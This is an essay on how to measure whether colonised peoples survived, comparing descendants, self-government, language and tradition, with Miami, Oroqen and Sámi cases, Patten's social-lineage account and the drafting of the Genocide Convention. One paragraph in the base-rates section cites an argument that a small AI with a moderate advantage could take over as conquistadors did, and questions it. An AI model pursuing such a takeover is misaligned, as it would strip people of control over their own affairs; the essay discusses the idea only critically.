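# Language loss and cultural assimilation as measures of whether a people survived

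## Why it matters how a people's survival is measured

The Miami are a Native American people whose homeland lies in what is now Indiana. Several thousand people claim the Miami language as their heritage, and the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma governs itself as a nation, yet almost nobody spoke the language from the 1960s to the 1990s. An observer in 1980 would have said that the Miami had survived colonisation if the measure was descendants, but not if it was speakers.

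In *Refusing “Endangered Languages” Narratives*, Leonard (2023), a linguist and citizen of the Miami tribe, tells the history of its language. US agents forced many Miami families from Indiana to a reservation in Kansas in 1846, and in the late 1860s the government moved some of them again, to what is now Oklahoma. Each removal split the community. Federal boarding schools then forbade children to speak their own languages and punished those who did. By the end of the 1960s, English had replaced Miami almost completely. In the 1990s, members of the tribe began to learn the language again from written records, and many Miami people use it now. A count of speakers in 1850, 1980 and today would show the number falling almost to nothing and then rising.

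A people here means a group that regards itself as one across generations, such as the Crow of Montana or the Pitjantjatjara of central Australia. A people differs from a population because it can end even if everyone in it lives to old age and has children. This happens when the grandchildren think of themselves as something else.

### Four measures

Most tests of whether a people survived look at its descendants, its self-government, its language or its other traditions.

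By the descendant measure, a people survives if its descendants, or people who identify with it, are alive. The Chumash of California survive by this measure because, as Woodbury notes in *What is an endangered language?*, a leaflet for the Linguistic Society of America, they lost their languages but kept their identity as Chumash. Even this measure requires deciding who belongs. Outsiders often call a Miami person with one Miami grandparent "part Miami", while the tribe's own cultural programmes teach that every citizen is wholly Miami, regardless of ancestry.

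By the measure of self-government, a people survives if it still makes binding decisions for itself as a political body. The Navajo Nation, for example, has a president and local units of government. After Arizona's voters ended bilingual education in 2000, the state's attorney general issued an opinion that the new law did not apply to Arizona's Indians because of tribal sovereignty. This account comes from an early-2000s essay by Cultural Survival, an organisation that campaigns for Indigenous peoples.

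The language measure, which is simpler to state, counts a people as surviving if its language is still spoken at a stated level of vitality. Greenlanders meet this standard because they have kept their own language, Kalaallisut, while also learning Danish.

The tradition measure covers practices, beliefs and institutions other than language. In the summer of 2000, artists in the Hopi village of Mishongnovi taught traditional crafts to children and teenagers, a clear example of tradition continuing. But they also designed the programme to immerse the children in the Hopi language, which makes the two measures hard to separate in this case. A card of Iñupiaq values from Alaska, reproduced in the Cultural Survival essay, lists knowledge of language alongside sharing, humour and success in hunting. Analysts can separate language from other traditions for the sake of counting, though many of the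 people they count would not make that distinction.

### How a people comes to stop speaking its language

Contact, the start of lasting relations between a people and a technologically stronger society, can come long before any loss of language. Evenki speakers in Siberia borrowed the Russian word for a match, *spička*, when most Evenki still spoke only Evenki. They changed it to *ispička* because Evenki words could not begin with two consonants. Grenoble and Osipov (2023), in *The dynamics of bilingualism in language shift ecologies*, use the example to show what borrowing looked like before the shift to Russian began. They add that people in many communities lived with two languages for generations until social relations between the groups changed.

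The change is often in the pressure to assimilate. People assimilate when they take on the language and ways of another people, by force, pressure or choice. Force is easy to recognise. In the 1880s the US government required all schooling for Indians to be in English and banned ceremonies such as the Sun Dance of the Plains peoples, and in 1894 it sent 19 Hopi men to the military prison on Alcatraz for refusing to send their children to school. Choice is harder to establish. In *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), an expert group convened by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, counted a community's low opinion of its own language among the causes of loss, but observed that such opinions often come from outside pressure. Leonard objects to the familiar explanation that people switch languages to find work. Needing English for a job explains why people would learn it, but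 not why they would stop speaking Miami, since most people in most of the world have managed with more than one language.

In the usual model, language shift, a community's move from one language to another, takes three generations. The parents are fluent in the old language. Their children grow up bilingual, speaking the old language at home and the dominant one at school and work. The grandchildren speak only the dominant language. *Arabic as a home language in Sweden* describes this model as a popular version of older theories. The model starts from immigrants, which matters because when a family in Sweden stops speaking Arabic, hundreds of millions of people elsewhere still speak it, whereas the Oroqen, a small people of northern China, have no other country where their language is safe.

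*Generational compression and the shifting anchors of identity*, a 2026 study, describes language loss in one Oroqen family. Omon, from the grandparents' generation, is the only fluent speaker. The parents understand Oroqen and can speak in simple sentences, but they used Mandarin at school and work, and Mandarin then entered the home through Han Chinese spouses and the children's schooling. Competence fell sharply in the next generation. Omon judges identity strictly by language, asking, "If you can't even speak Oroqen, what kind of Oroqen are you?", but she concedes that a few phrases are better than nothing.

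Three generations is only a rule of thumb for how long a community takes to lose its language. Woodbury reports that in some Yupik communities in Alaska, children went from all speaking Yupik to speaking only English in twenty years, while Onondaga and Mohawk, in New York and Canada, have declined for more than two centuries and still have speakers. A language shift can also stop before the language is lost. In a survey of Sámi people, *Can policies improve language vitality?* found that 75% of respondents' grandparents in Norway had used Sámi, compared with 23% of respondents; in Sweden, the share fell from 53% to 20%. Yet the share of respondents who now speak mostly Sámi with their small children is about the same as the share who spoke mostly Sámi with their parents at that age. Those who grew up with the language seem, on the whole, to be passing it on.

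When children learn a language or tradition from their elders as they grow up, linguists call it intergenerational transmission. According to Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*, part of a widely used catalogue of the world's languages, scholars generally agree that transmission is the key factor in judging how safe a language is. Simply counting speakers is therefore misleading. If parents stopped teaching a language in 1950, a census taker in 2020 would still find speakers in their seventies and might record the language as living. The linguist Michael Krauss, in a 1992 essay that Leonard quotes, compared such languages to species that can no longer reproduce and judged them already doomed unless something dramatic reversed their course.

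Unlike an extinct species, a language can sometimes return after its last fluent speaker dies. *Rethinking language extinction when sleeping languages reawaken*, from the University of Leeds, points out that pieces of the language often remain in place names, family names, songs and rituals. Written records may also survive. Leonard (2011) explains in *Challenging “Extinction” through Modern Miami Language Practices* that the Miami had about three hundred years of such records, which made their language's return possible. The UNESCO group warned that nobody can ever revive an extinct language without adequate documentation.

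For this reason many linguists separate dormant languages from extinct ones. A dormant language has no fluent speakers left, but a living community still claims it. Members of such communities often prefer to call the language "sleeping". Ethnologue reserves "extinct" for a language that nobody identifies with any longer, while the UNESCO group used the word for any language without speakers. Miami in 1980 would therefore have been extinct by the UNESCO group's definition and dormant by Ethnologue's, although Leonard reports that Ethnologue had itself listed it as extinct. In 2007 a twelve-year-old girl at a Miami youth camp asked, "If myaamia was a dead language, how would we be able to speak it?" The catalogue behind the Endangered Languages Project's *Silent Tongues* avoids "extinct" for recent cases, partly because researchers have sometimes found more speakers after a language's supposed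 end, and it calls a dormant language "awakening" once a revival is under way. Leonard argues that officials who believe a language is extinct have no reason to pay for teaching it.

### Base rates, and two claims about one history

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. To estimate whether a new restaurant will last five years, they can start with the share of earlier restaurants in the same town that did, then adjust for whatever is unusual about this one. The method requires a list of past cases and a clear rule for what counts as the outcome.

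Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have turned to colonial contact because history holds many cases of a society meeting another with better technology, but no finished case of humans living beside machines generally more capable than themselves. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, drew on the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean to argue that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes take over a large region. He denied that he had picked only the successes, arguing that three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades could hardly be coincidence. But three cases don't establish how often such attempts succeed, and he himself wrote that they prove nothing about AI. All three are also cases of a change of rulers, which a people's language can survive.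 The Aztec empire fell in 1521, but people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, its main language.

Much of the disagreement over what colonial history shows comes from how survival is measured. Someone who counts the people who identify with a colonised group may say that most such peoples still exist, while someone who counts speakers of their languages may say that most were destroyed, and both can be right. According to figures published by Cultural Survival, more than two million people in the United States identified as American Indians around 2000, but only about 362,000 of them, fewer than one in five, spoke an Indigenous language. The number of such languages had fallen to 154, roughly half the number in 1492.

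It also matters whether one counts persons or peoples. Navajo accounted for about 41% of the 362,000 speakers, so any total of persons depends heavily on what happens to that one people. A count of languages gives Navajo the same weight as Coos or Eyak, two of the seven languages, out of 154, that had one speaker each.

Sometimes a writer switches between measures of survival without noticing. Woodbury acknowledges in his leaflet that the Chumash outlived their languages, but also describes European invaders "exterminating" the Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century. The killing was real, and an unknown number of languages ended with it. But thousands of people in Tasmania today trace their descent to the island's first inhabitants and identify as Aboriginal, so the Tasmanians survived if survival is measured by descendants.

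### The steps of a count

Anyone who wants a figure that others can check has to make a series of decisions, preferably in this order.

1. Choose what must continue: descendants, self-government, language or other traditions. The choice should come before the results are in, because a person who has seen the results can pick the measure that suits the argument.

2. List the units as they stood at contact. A list of the peoples who exist today leaves out those who vanished and makes survival look more common than it was. The older list is much harder to draw up. Some languages disappeared before anyone wrote them down, and linguists often disagree about where a dialect ends and a language begins.

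3. Grade each unit by the same questions. For a language these include who speaks it, how old the youngest speakers are and what they use it for. Even the number of speakers is less solid than it looks. Grenoble and Osipov, who work with the Even people of north-eastern Russia, distinguish fluent traditional speakers from people who once spoke the language and have forgotten parts of it, and from younger people who never fully learned it. A census may put all of them in one column.

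4. Set a threshold and a date. Woodbury cites a survey of the 194 native languages that remained in North America around 2000. If a single speaker is enough, at least 189 of them had survived, or 97%. If both adults and children must speak the language, the figure is 33, or 17%. Neither percentage includes the languages that had already gone, which is the second step's problem again.

5. Put the same peoples through the other measures. In 1980 the Miami pass on descendants and fail on language, and only a comparison across many peoples can show whether that pattern is common or rare.

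6. Draw the conclusion last, and state the measure, the threshold and the date along with it. A forecaster who wants a base rate for the survival of descendants cannot borrow one from a count of languages, and the rate at which empires fell will not serve for either.

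## Choosing what has to continue

Behind each measure of survival there is usually a view about what was bad about losing the people in the first place.

### Descendants

The case for counting descendants starts from the premise that only persons, not languages, can suffer, prosper or hold rights. If the grandchildren of a language's last speaker are healthy, free and content to speak English, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues along these lines in *Multiculturalism*, an essay collection from the early 1990s. He writes that the point of protecting a way of life is to secure respect for the people who live it, and that their claim to respect does not depend on how excellent their culture is.

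But Habermas also holds that people form their identities inside shared traditions, so nobody can fully protect the person while destroying the traditions. That makes descendants a poor measure even for someone who cares only about persons. Suppose a government takes every newborn of a small people, places each one with a kind family from the majority, and never tells them where they came from. The parents have lost their children, and in two generations nobody thinks of themselves as belonging to that people. Yet a count of descendants would show complete survival, because every line of descent continues.

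Counting only those who identify with the people leaves out the adopted children, but it introduces a different error, because having an identity is not the same as sharing a culture. The political theorist Alan Patten (2011) draws this distinction in *Rethinking Culture*, citing the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's argument that Americans increasingly identify with groups that barely exist any longer as distinct cultures. Someone whom a culture formed from birth may also be indifferent to it, or despise it, and would never claim it on a census.

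### Land and authority

Some Indigenous scholars would reject a count of songs and speakers as a measure of survival, just as firmly as they would reject a count of descendants. Alfred and Corntassel (2005) argue in *Being Indigenous* that Indigenous peoples are distinct because they live on particular lands, oppose the colonial states that spread over those lands, and are conscious of that struggle. If so, a people whose children still sing the old songs, but on land that others own and in schools that others run, survives on terms that others set, since the government that pays for its language classes can stop paying. An essay published by ICT, a Native American news outlet, similarly distinguishes tribes from ethnic groups. Both may have a shared history and customs, but a tribe also has a territory and claims a right to govern itself that is older than the United States.

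Deciding what counts as governing is difficult. Holm (2000), in *Sovereignty and Peoplehood*, traces the word "sovereignty" to medieval Europe, where sovereignty rested on the power to coerce and to hold territory. A researcher who looks for a president and a court will find them in the Navajo Nation, but may overlook a people whose elders settle disputes without holding any state-recognised office. *Nindanishinaabewimin*, a dissertation on the Ojibwe between 1854 and 1954, argues that they maintained their sovereignty through decades that scholars usually treat as the low point of Indian history.

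Others doubt that sovereignty is the right thing to look for. In *Sovereignty's Betrayals*, the anthropologist Michael Brown (2007) supports a high level of Indigenous control over land and government but questions whether sovereignty is the most constructive way to frame that demand. *Actually Existing Indian Nations*, an essay by a scholar who grew up on the Leech Lake Ojibwe reservation, warns that nationalist theory can misdescribe Native communities, all of which have long been modern and diverse. A tribal council can function well while many of the tribe's citizens live in distant cities and have little to do with it.

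### Quebec's wish for future French-speakers

The best-known defence of counting language as part of a people's survival comes from Quebec. When the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor wrote about the province in the early 1990s, its laws barred French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools. Businesses with more than fifty employees had to operate in French, and commercial signs could be only in French. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the sign rule, but Quebec re-enacted it under a clause that lets legislatures override some rulings for a limited time.

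Taylor considers whether a government could defend such laws by treating French as a resource like clean air, which it keeps available for anyone who wants it. He concludes that this leaves out most of what Quebec is trying to do, because its policies also "actively seek to create members of the community" by ensuring that there will be people who want French. He thinks a liberal state may pursue that aim as long as it protects fundamental liberties such as free speech and due process, and he does not count the language of a shop sign among them. On his account, children learning the language is itself what its speakers want, as well as a sign that the language will last.

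Habermas replies that nobody can conserve cultures the way conservationists conserve species, because a tradition continues only if the people it has shaped find it convincing. A state that guaranteed a tradition's survival would take away their freedom to accept or reject it. The state can give every citizen a fair chance to grow up in a tradition and pass it on, but it has to let the next generation leave. Habermas applies this even to relatively closed groups such as the Pennsylvania Amish.

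Appiah illustrates the objection with arranged marriages. Some parents of Indian origin in Britain want to arrange them for daughters who resist, and liberals side with the daughters. He sees no reason to judge differently when a whole generation wants to fix how the next will live. He also notes that Quebeckers want their own descendants to speak French, and would not be satisfied by paying unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific. But he admits that no upbringing is neutral. Children don't start with values of their own, so somebody has to teach them, and in most modern societies government schools do much of this. If Quebec's francophones held back out of respect for their children's autonomy, English-language television would still shape the children.

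Both replies are about what a state may do to keep a culture going. Neither gives a reason to think the language measure is inaccurate, since a researcher can record that a language has gone without holding that anyone should have been made to speak it. But they do affect how to read the record. In an interview that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Do people have cultural rights?* (2005), Appiah remarked that farming as a way of life is dying in the United States, but not because anyone is shooting farmers' children. It matters to nearly everyone whether speakers gave up a language freely or teachers beat it out of them, so a count should record the cause of each loss separately. The Miami children in the boarding schools never had the choice that Habermas wants to protect. Habermas accepts that endangered Indigenous cultures have special moral claims to support, because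 the majority culture took over their country.

### Peoplehood and persistence

A count can use more than one trait. *Peoplehood* (Holm, Pearson and Chavis, 2003) describes a people by its language, sacred history, territory and ceremonial cycle, or the rituals that recur through the year. The paper offers this model as a shared starting point for American Indian studies, intended for both quantitative and interpretive research. The four parts support one another. A community might hold a ceremony at a particular mountain, in the old language, to mark an event that its sacred history places there. If a mining company blocks access to the mountain, the ceremony, its vocabulary and the story all become harder to teach.

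This helps explain why one loss so often leads to others. But the list alone does not settle how many parts a people can lose and still count as surviving. If all four are required, the Miami would not have counted in 1980, when they had almost no speakers and their tribal government was in Oklahoma, far from the Indiana homeland. If any one part is enough, almost every people with living descendants counts.

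The anthropologist Edward Spicer, whose work on enduring peoples influenced the model, defined a people more loosely, as those who hold, at a given time, a certain set of beliefs and feelings about historical events. Language, land and ritual can all sustain those beliefs, but they aren't part of the definition, so any one of them can lapse without ending the people. The Miami of 1980 easily meet this definition if they still thought of the removals to Kansas and Oklahoma as things that had happened to *them*.

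Spicer also had a theory of how such peoples form. A state or similar large organisation presses on a group, the group resists, and the conflict produces intense solidarity and a wish to carry on. He thought these peoples were more stable than states, which often break up into such peoples when they collapse. If he was right, heavy pressure can make a people more likely to vanish but may also help hold it together. The weakness of his definition is that it requires so little. Somebody who knows and cares about the story of the removals still counts, even if they otherwise live like their neighbours.

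### Patten's chain of upbringing

With all of these measures, it is hard to tell change from loss. English people today share few beliefs with English people in 1400, yet nobody says that the English died out. Patten's "social lineage" account, which tries to explain why, is the most careful attempt to distinguish change from loss.

He begins by rejecting any list of essential beliefs or practices, because members of a culture disagree with one another and outsiders share many of their views. Worse, if a culture is defined as a certain set of beliefs, it ends whenever its members change their minds. Requiring most of the items on a longer list does not help much, since a high cut-off excludes some members and a low one includes neighbouring peoples.

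The next candidate, choice, cannot distinguish a culture that changes from one that fails to survive. The philosopher Will Kymlicka had suggested that a culture changes when its own members choose to alter it, whereas its survival is in danger when outsiders make the choices. Patten tests this with the case of Misael, a Machiguenga man from the Peruvian Amazon whom the ecologist John Terborgh had written about in 2002. Misael, a legendary archer, moved his family to the river port of Boca Manu because the school there was better than the missionaries' school in his village. Nobody in Boca Manu needs an archer, so he does menial work. His children will grow up speaking Spanish. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will end, even though no outsider forced any of them to go.

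Terborgh's critics answered that Machiguenga culture had always been changing, through contact with Incas, Spaniards, missionaries and rubber companies. He replied that those changes were gradual, while the change at Boca Manu was fundamental. Patten thinks Terborgh reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, since a culture can survive even fundamental change. The deciding factor at Boca Manu is who will shape the children. They grew up mostly among Machiguengas in the village, but in the town other people run the school, the economy and the local government, and most of the people the children meet will not be Machiguenga.

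Patten's test is control over socialisation, which includes everything that shapes the beliefs and values of newcomers, such as family, school, work, government, media and the language itself. A culture continues when, and to the extent that, its existing members control the settings in which a successor group is socialised, and that group then does the same for the next. Patten compares this to the way biologists define a species by its line of descent rather than by a checklist of traits. Habermas's objection to treating cultures like species was aimed at conserving them by law, so it does not conflict with Patten's comparison. The successors can be immigrants as well as children, and the culture continues even if they rebel against everything their elders taught them.

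Patten's example is again Quebec. In the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, the province abandoned much of its old way of life, including the Catholic Church's control of its schools and hospitals. Patten argues that the culture changed enormously but was not lost, because the people who changed it had grown up among francophone Quebeckers and went on to raise the next generation of them. In *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values* (2013), a reply to a critic, Patten adds examples of peoples who gave up their languages but stayed distinct: the Pueblo and, with some hesitation, the Irish.

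### A conversion and a boarding school

An invented example is a people who change their religion over four generations. In the first, everyone keeps the old ceremonies. A few adults hear a travelling preacher, convert, and bring up their children in both faiths. Some of those children become preachers themselves and teach in their own language. By the fourth generation everybody is Christian and nobody can perform the ceremonies. A strict tradition measure counts this as a loss. The peoplehood model counts it as a partial loss, since the ceremonial cycle has gone and the Bible may have displaced the sacred history. Under Patten's test the culture continued throughout, because the people's own members socialized the young at every step.

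The result changes if foreign missionaries build the school, appoint the teachers and train the clergy abroad. The fourth generation holds exactly the same beliefs as before, but Patten's test shows a break to the extent that outsiders ran its upbringing. Patten intends this result, but it will disappoint anyone who valued the ceremonies for their own sake. He concedes that continuity does not guarantee any particular practice and only makes the practices people care about more likely to last than they would be inside the dominant culture.

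Patten's 2011 definition of control handles badly what should be an easy case, the removal of children to schools run by outsiders. He calls state-run residential schools an especially brutal attempt to extinguish a culture. Yet under his definition, a culture's members control a school if they are most of its teachers and decision-makers "and/or" if a significant number of the pupils come from their families. Read literally, this puts a boarding school full of Miami children under Miami control, even if all the staff are white and the Miami language is banned. Patten's 2013 wording is better because it makes control depend both on who fills a setting and on who holds authority there. The boarding school scores high on the first and zero on the second. Anyone using the test should use the 2013 wording and report the two parts separately.

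Even then, removal rarely ends a culture all at once. Some children stay home or come back for the summer, and grandparents go on teaching those they can reach. Patten counts a culture as gone only when its members no longer control *any* of the key settings in which young people grow up. That is a low bar for survival, much like counting a language as alive because one person speaks it. For the same reason, he denies that conquest is itself cultural loss. His critic William James Booth argued that the British conquest of New France in 1759 must have broken the culture's continuity, since the settlers lost control of the state. Patten answers that the state is only one setting among many, and that French-speakers lost self-government but kept their culture because their families, churches and language stayed largely under their control.

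Booth's other objection was that the account is circular, because one must know who the members are before one can tell whether they control the schools. Patten replies that people become members through their upbringing, as a Somali family becomes American by living, working and going to school in America. Circularity is less of a problem when counting which peoples survived, because a list of peoples drawn up at contact supplies the first generation, and the researcher can follow the chain of upbringing from there.

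A chain of transmission can split, as when French culture of 1600 had two successors by 1800, one in France and one in Canada. Patten holds that both continued the older culture, although they now differed from each other. A researcher has to decide whether to count that as one survival or two. A chain can also break and resume. Patten allows for revivals in which people learn from texts because no living members remain to teach them, but then nobody controls anyone's upbringing in his sense, and he deals with the matter in footnotes. Control over upbringing also doesn't show whether inherited practices still make sense to the people who perform them, a question the philosopher Jonathan Lear asked about the Crow.

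### What to write down before counting

Researchers should write down their measure in a form that a stranger could apply. "Culture" is too vague. "At least one school in which members of the people hold most of the teaching posts" is narrow, and perhaps wrong, but two researchers who used it would get the same answer. Patten accepts that what counts as a distinct culture depends partly on which questions researchers think are important, so they should also state why they chose their measure.

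The second entry records whose judgement decides doubtful cases. The published quarrel over the Machiguenga was between outside researchers, and outsiders have made bad mistakes, as when linguists listed the Miami language as extinct. Asking the people themselves could correct such mistakes but would introduce another bias, because those who still think of themselves as members will mostly answer that their people survived, while the descendants who left the group generations ago are not there to be asked. Members also disagree with each other. Omon's strict test of who is Oroqen, for example, would exclude some of her own relatives. A sensible rule is to record the members' verdict and the outside measure in separate columns, and to note where the members are split.

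Finally, the researcher has to say whether survival is yes-or-no or a matter of degree. Patten's phrase "to the extent that" suggests degrees, and the possible cut-offs vary widely. The lowest is control of any key setting. One of the highest is what Kymlicka calls a societal culture, in which people can find work, schooling, worship and public life without mastering another group's language. Patten agrees that francophone Quebec meets that standard, and notes that the Machiguenga arguably did not, even before families like Misael's moved away.

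A graded count needs no cut-off, but the average grade can mislead. The average is one half if each of ten peoples still controls half of the settings in which its children grow up, but also if five peoples still control all of these settings and the other five control none. The researcher should therefore publish each people's grade as well as the average.

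## How courts and governments have tested survival

Judges who hear genocide charges or land claims have to answer yes or no, as do officials who decide whether a group is a tribe. Researchers can instead grade each people's survival and let readers decide how much is enough. Courts and governments use some tests to determine whether someone tried to destroy a people, and others to determine whether a people has continued.

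A hypothetical case shows how far the answers can differ. Two thousand people live in three villages on a river, where settlers arrived in 1850. In 1880 the government opened a day school in each village, and the minister told parliament that the aim was to eliminate the local language. Teachers beat children who spoke it. The children went home every night, so families stayed together, but parents began speaking the settlers' language to them to spare them the beatings. The last fluent speaker died in 1960. Most villagers still marry within the three villages and take their disputes to a council of elders.

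### Lemkin's definition and the 1947 draft

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who had escaped to the United States, coined the word "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944) for the destruction of a nation or an ethnic group. He took his examples from the German occupation. He generally used the word to mean a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, with the aim of annihilating the group. Those foundations included its institutions, language, religion and economy as well as the health and lives of its members, so the word was not restricted to killing. In Lemkin's account, the occupier destroys the "national pattern" of the oppressed group and imposes its own, either on the people who remain or on the land after removing them.

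In August 1940, the German occupiers of Luxembourg decreed that schools must teach only in German. They also required people with non-German first names to take German ones. They classed Luxembourgers as related to Germans by blood and meant to absorb them, so on Lemkin's account a nation could be a target even if nearly all its members lived. But he did not think the loss of a language was enough by itself to show genocide. Culture was one of eight fields in which he saw the Germans attacking nations, and he rejected "Germanization" as a term for their treatment of the Poles because it implied that the Poles would survive as human beings. The village schools on the river would be evidence of genocide in his sense only if they were part of a wider plan to end the river people as a group.

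The United Nations began turning the idea into a treaty in 1947. Its secretariat consulted Lemkin and two other experts, Vespasian Pella and Henri Donnedieu de Vabres. According to Schabas, in *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention*, Donnedieu de Vabres called their draft a "maximum programme" from which governments could choose. It covered physical genocide, such as killing; biological genocide, such as preventing births; and what the drafters called cultural genocide, the destruction by brutal means of a group's specific characteristics.

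Abtahi (2021), in *Adjudicating attacks targeting culture*, traces the cultural clause through successive meetings. The 1947 version listed five methods, two of which concerned language: banning the national language "even in private intercourse", and systematically destroying books printed in it or forbidding new ones. The others were transferring children to another group, exiling the people who represented the culture, and destroying monuments and religious objects.

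Lemkin wanted the clause to cover only cultural genocide, by which he meant the use of drastic methods to bring about the rapid and complete disappearance of a group's cultural, moral and religious life. He excluded "moderate coercion", such as forbidding schools that taught a group's language, closing its newspapers and keeping the language out of the courts. By that standard the river people probably suffered forced assimilation rather than cultural genocide, because nobody forbade their language at home and it took eighty years to disappear.

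In the spring of 1948 a committee of seven governments rewrote the clause to cover any deliberate act intended to destroy the "language, religion, or culture" of a national, racial or religious group. One of its examples was a ban on using the group's language in daily life or in schools. The village schools would probably have met this definition, given what the minister told parliament. This was the closest the language measure came to having the force of international criminal law, since a prosecutor could have proved the crime by showing an intent to destroy the language, without showing an intent to destroy its speakers.

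### The vote of October 1948

The General Assembly's legal committee debated the clause on cultural genocide on 25 October 1948. Pakistan argued that the goal of genocide was to destroy a group's ideas, values and "very soul", and that killing was only a means, so it made no sense to punish one means and permit another. It added that millions of people in the East cared more about their sacred books and shrines than about life. China thought cultural genocide might do even more harm than killing, because it was less visible and attacked a whole population.

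Denmark argued that it would show no sense of proportion to put gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same treaty. France had already warned that the clause on cultural genocide would invite political interference in the domestic affairs of states. Many governments said that the protection of minorities belonged with human rights, not criminal law. Pakistan objected that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then still in draft, could not make anything a crime. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration the day after the genocide treaty, but the Declaration contained no protection for minorities.

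Some delegates were open about their worries. Sweden feared accusations over the conversion of the Sámi to Christianity. New Zealand pointed out that a UN body had just described tribal structure in Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, as an obstacle to progress, so the UN itself might be accused. South Africa warned of misuse where "primitive or backward groups" were concerned. These governments could see the clause applying to themselves or their friends. Their motives don't refute Denmark's point about proportion, which is a good one. Voting for the clause was hardly proof of concern for minorities either, since the Soviet Union voted for it.

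The committee removed the clause by 25 votes to 16, with 4 abstentions. A Soviet attempt to restore it in the full Assembly on 9 December failed by 31 votes to 14, with 10 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States opposed the clause both times.

The forcible transfer of children was the only one of the five cultural methods from 1947 to remain in the treaty. Two days before the vote, Greece had persuaded the committee, by 20 votes to 13, to add it to the article on physical and biological genocide. Venezuela's delegate later explained that it belonged there because, even if the children moved to a richer and healthier society and suffered no physical harm, their new customs, religion and language would amount to the destruction of their group, whose future depended on them. The newborns placed with kind families are nearly the same case, which a count of descendants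 would record as complete survival. The Genocide Convention treats that case as genocide if the government intended to destroy the group. The provision does not cover the river people, because their children came home every night.

### What the judges in Krstić meant by destruction

The final text of the Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part", but doesn't define "destroy". The ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, considered its meaning in the case of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed 7,000 to 8,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica and expelled about 25,000 other people. Krstić's lawyers argued that an army intending to destroy the group would not have bused the women and children to safety.

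The trial judges in *Krstić* held in 2001 that genocide requires an intent to destroy a group physically or biologically, so an attack on its culture alone would not qualify. They still found that genocide had been committed at Srebrenica. They reasoned that the killers must have known that the loss of two or three generations of men in a patriarchal society, together with the expulsion of everyone else, would end the Muslim community there. They took the demolition of Muslim homes and the main mosque as further evidence of intent to destroy the group. The prosecution had told the court that what remained of the community survived in many cases "only in the biological sense", which fairly describes a people that meets the descendant measure but few others.

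In 2004 the appeal judges kept the requirement that the intended destruction be physical or biological. One of them, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, agreed in his *Partial Dissenting Opinion* that genocide had occurred, but thought the requirement confused the acts of genocide with the intent behind them. He argued that although the acts listed in the Convention mostly have to be physical or biological, the intent does not, because the Convention protects the group, and what makes people a group is often intangible. By his reasoning, someone who kills a people's few ritual specialists so that the rest will drift apart intends to destroy the group, even if he wants the rest to live.

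One of the listed acts is causing "serious bodily or mental harm" to members of a group. If the beatings were bad enough to count, and the minister wanted the river people to cease to exist as a people, the schools could be genocidal under Shahabuddeen's reading but not under the majority's.

Abtahi thinks judges have read too much into the 1948 vote. In his view, delegates often did not distinguish destroying a group from killing its members, so the records leave unclear what kind of destruction the Convention requires. He may be right about the records, but most governments plainly did not want to be liable for what they did to minority languages. When they wrote the International Criminal Court's statute in 1998, they greatly widened the definition of crimes against humanity but, as Schabas notes, still kept the 1948 definition of genocide.

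### Three commissions and a declaration

Public inquiries, which cannot convict anyone, have gone further than the courts. In 1997, Australia's human rights commission published *Bringing Them Home*, its report on the removal of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children. The commission found that the removals were genocide under the Convention's provision on transferring children, because they mainly aimed to absorb the children so that their distinct identities would disappear. Many officials believed they were acting for the children's good, but the commission held that mixed motives were no defence. A few months later, in *Kruger v Commonwealth*, Australia's High Court rejected a claim that the Northern Territory's removal law had authorised genocide. The two conclusions are less contradictory than they look, because the judges were interpreting the powers the law gave officials,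 where they found no intent to destroy a group, while the commission was judging the purpose of a policy over decades.

In its 2015 report on the residential schools for Indigenous children, Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the schools a central element of a policy of cultural genocide, a term that governments had kept out of the treaty. The commission defined cultural genocide as destroying "those structures and practices that allow the group to continue as a group". The methods it described included seizing land, banning languages and persecuting spiritual leaders, but it gave most weight to breaking up families so that parents could not pass on their values and identity. On this definition, the river people's government attempted cultural genocide and only partly succeeded, because it ended the language but the marriages, the council and the families carried on.

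The Yoorrook Justice Commission, which investigated injustice against First Peoples in the Australian state of Victoria, found in its 2025 final report that genocide had taken place there. The report used Lemkin's 1944 phrase about a coordinated plan of different actions, and counted the destruction of languages and forced assimilation alongside mass killing, disease and the removal of children. Three of the five commissioners did not approve the inclusion of the key findings. The finding would not help the river people much in any case, because the loss of language in Victoria was one part of a catastrophe that had reduced the Aboriginal population to a small fraction of its former size.

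The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples of 2007 supports the river people's case most clearly. Article 8 gives Indigenous peoples and individuals a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture, and requires states to provide ways to prevent and redress both. Beating children for speaking their language is enough to violate that right, without proof of an intent to kill or that the people came to an end. But the declaration is not a treaty, and governments removed the term "cultural genocide" from an earlier draft. Only Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the final text, and all four have since endorsed it.

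### How a group becomes a tribe in American law

Tests of continuity require a people to prove facts about itself. In the United States, a group seeking federal recognition as a tribe can petition the Department of the Interior under rules known as Part 83, which set seven criteria. Four require petitioners to show that outsiders have identified them as an Indian entity since 1900, that they have been a distinct community throughout that time, that they have held political authority over their members for the same period, and that their members descend from a historical tribe. The other three cover a governing document, overlap with other tribes' membership, and whether Congress has barred a federal relationship with the group.

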